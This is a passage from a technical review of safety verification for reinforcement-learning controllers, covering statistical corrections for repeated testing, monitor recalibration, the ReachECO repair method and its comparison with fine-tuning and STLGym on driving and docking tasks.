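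The engineer can also make every test stricter. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% over 20 candidates, each test may have a false-pass chance of at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.25%. This takes 57 clean runs per test, since 0.9⁵⁷ is just below 0.0025. Doubling the runs per test is enough to cover 20 tests, provided the engineer fixes the maximum number of tests in advance.

A calibrated monitor has to be recalibrated on new runs after the policy is trained further. Wan and colleagues describe monitors that predict a trajectory's robustness and attach an error margin based on runs with known outcomes. If 95% of the errors on those runs were below 0.3, a predicted robustness of 0.5 means a true value of at least 0.2 about 95% of the time. But those runs came from a particular policy, and after another round of training the agent may visit different states, where the errors are larger.

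Reuse can also affect model checking if the model is estimated from data. Chance errors in the data make some policies look safer than they are, and a loop that tries many policies is more likely to find one of these. A 95% confidence statement about one policy chosen beforehand doesn't cover a policy that the loop selected using the same data. An interval model avoids this problem if its confidence statement covers all its ranges at once, because the statement then applies to every policy, including the one the loop selects.

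### How ReachECO repairs a finished policy

The only detailed comparison of several arrangements on one task comes from Kresse and colleagues' experiments with ReachECO, their repair program. Like Trainify, it needs a policy that chooses one action for each box of states. They use networks that train by gradient descent but convert exactly into a logic circuit, so that a small extra circuit can change the action in one box and leave all the others alone. ReachECO works as follows:

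1. Compute the region the agent can reach, step by step, until some box leads to an unsafe state or into a known part of the losing set.
2. Search for other actions from that box that keep the agent safe. If there are none, go back one step and search for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
3. Combine the repairs. Two failures may call for different actions in the same box, so a solver looks for one action per box that satisfies all the requirements, preferring policies close to the original. If it finds none, the search goes further back.
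4. Resume verification from the earliest affected step.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always ends and that any policy it returns as repaired has passed verification. It will find a repair if the search tries every available action, the solver has enough time, and some policy on the same boxes is provably safe. Otherwise it may return "unknown", which doesn't mean that the original policy is unsafe or that no repair exists.

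This guarantee is stronger than any that fine-tuning can provide. Training a network further on its failures may never produce a policy that passes verification, because each correction can create new failures elsewhere.

### Patching and retraining on the same task

In the cruise-control task, a car has to avoid hitting a slower car in front. Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers and compared ReachECO with two loops that verify a controller, fine-tune it on the failures and verify it again. These loops work like verification in the loop, except that they start from a finished controller. They also compared ReachECO with STLGym, which continues training with a reward based on signal temporal logic and doesn't use the verifier's results.

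| Method | Information about danger | Certified | Time (s) | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Exact losing set | Yes | 2 | 8% |
| BBReach and fine-tuning | Exact losing set | Yes | 25 | 97% |
| NCubeV and fine-tuning | Exact losing set | Yes | 1,760 | 48% |
| ReachECO | Crash states only | Yes | 19 | 13% |
| STLGym | Crash states only | No | 47 (training only) | 41% |

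ReachECO and the BBReach loop are the fairest pair to compare, because they repair the same type of controller with the same information. Fine-tuning changed nearly every action, even though its training data included safe behaviour from the original controller to prevent this. That supports Jin and colleagues' concern about unpredictable side effects. But both fine-tuning loops ended in a certificate, so repeated training and verification can work, at least on a task with two variables.

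The comparison with STLGym is less fair. In this test, full braking was the only alternative action in ReachECO's search, because a search over 11 actions was too large. This restriction built in a strong clue about how to avoid a crash, which STLGym did not have. None of STLGym's controllers was completely safe, even in simulation.

ReachECO was also much faster when it had more information about the dangerous states. On a smaller version of the task, it took an average of 163 seconds when it had only the crash states, 29 seconds when it added to the losing set as it ran, and 3 seconds when it started with the exact losing set. A shield needs the same information, so the two methods become practical under similar conditions.

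Kresse and colleagues' other two tasks show how often simulation and proof disagree. One controller steered a simulated car past two obstacles without a violation in 1,000 runs, but failed verification at the third step. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the controller's action in 39 boxes, and the repaired controller passed. The test runs had almost never visited several of these boxes. The 1,000 runs are not enough to tell whether the verifier found a rare danger or only overestimated where the car could go.

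In a docking task, one of three controllers passed verification without any repair. Another had no violations in 1,000 runs but needed changes in five boxes. The third was safe in only 76% of runs from the required starting region and needed changes in 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of its total. The whole process took between 15 and 65 minutes per controller.

They also estimated the size of a patch that corrects every box from which the next step could be unsafe, including boxes the controller never enters. Such a patch amounts to a simple shield built into the circuit. It would need at least 87,000 small circuit elements for each controller, compared with at most about 6,400 for ReachECO's patches. The estimate concerns only size, so it doesn't show which approach gives a better policy.

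### The comparison nobody has made

Other experiments compare training with and without counterexamples. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification*, Raviv, Vistuch and colleagues (2026) used counterexamples to correct an agent on FrozenLake and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They report higher success rates and up to 70% fewer training episodes. Needing fewer episodes helps if each one takes a lot of time or computing, but the episode count excludes the verifier's computing time, so we can't tell from it whether the loop takes less computing overall.

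*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a less favourable result, though for stability rather than temporal logic. Its method trains a controller on carefully chosen samples, then improves it with a counterexample loop. On a cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor, the loop alone produced no controller that any of the verification methods could confirm. The first stage alone produced controllers that passed a trajectory-based check, so a good starting point mattered more than the counterexamples on these systems.

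None of these experiments compares all four arrangements on one task. A fair test would give each the same model, specification, type of policy and computing time. The first group would train to the end, check, and start again after a failure. The second would repair the finished policy, the third would train with counterexamples, and the fourth would train behind a shield. A fifth group, like the penalty loop suggested earlier as a comparison for CEGAL, should check every round but tell the learner only whether the policy passed. The experimenters would record how often each group ends with a certified policy, how well that policy does its task, how many violations occur during training, and how the policy performs in a fresh test outside the model.

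Zhou and Li's smallest grid would be a practical place to start. Fifty rounds of CEGAL take a little over a minute there, so a hundred runs of that length, enough to separate the method's effect from chance, would take about two hours.
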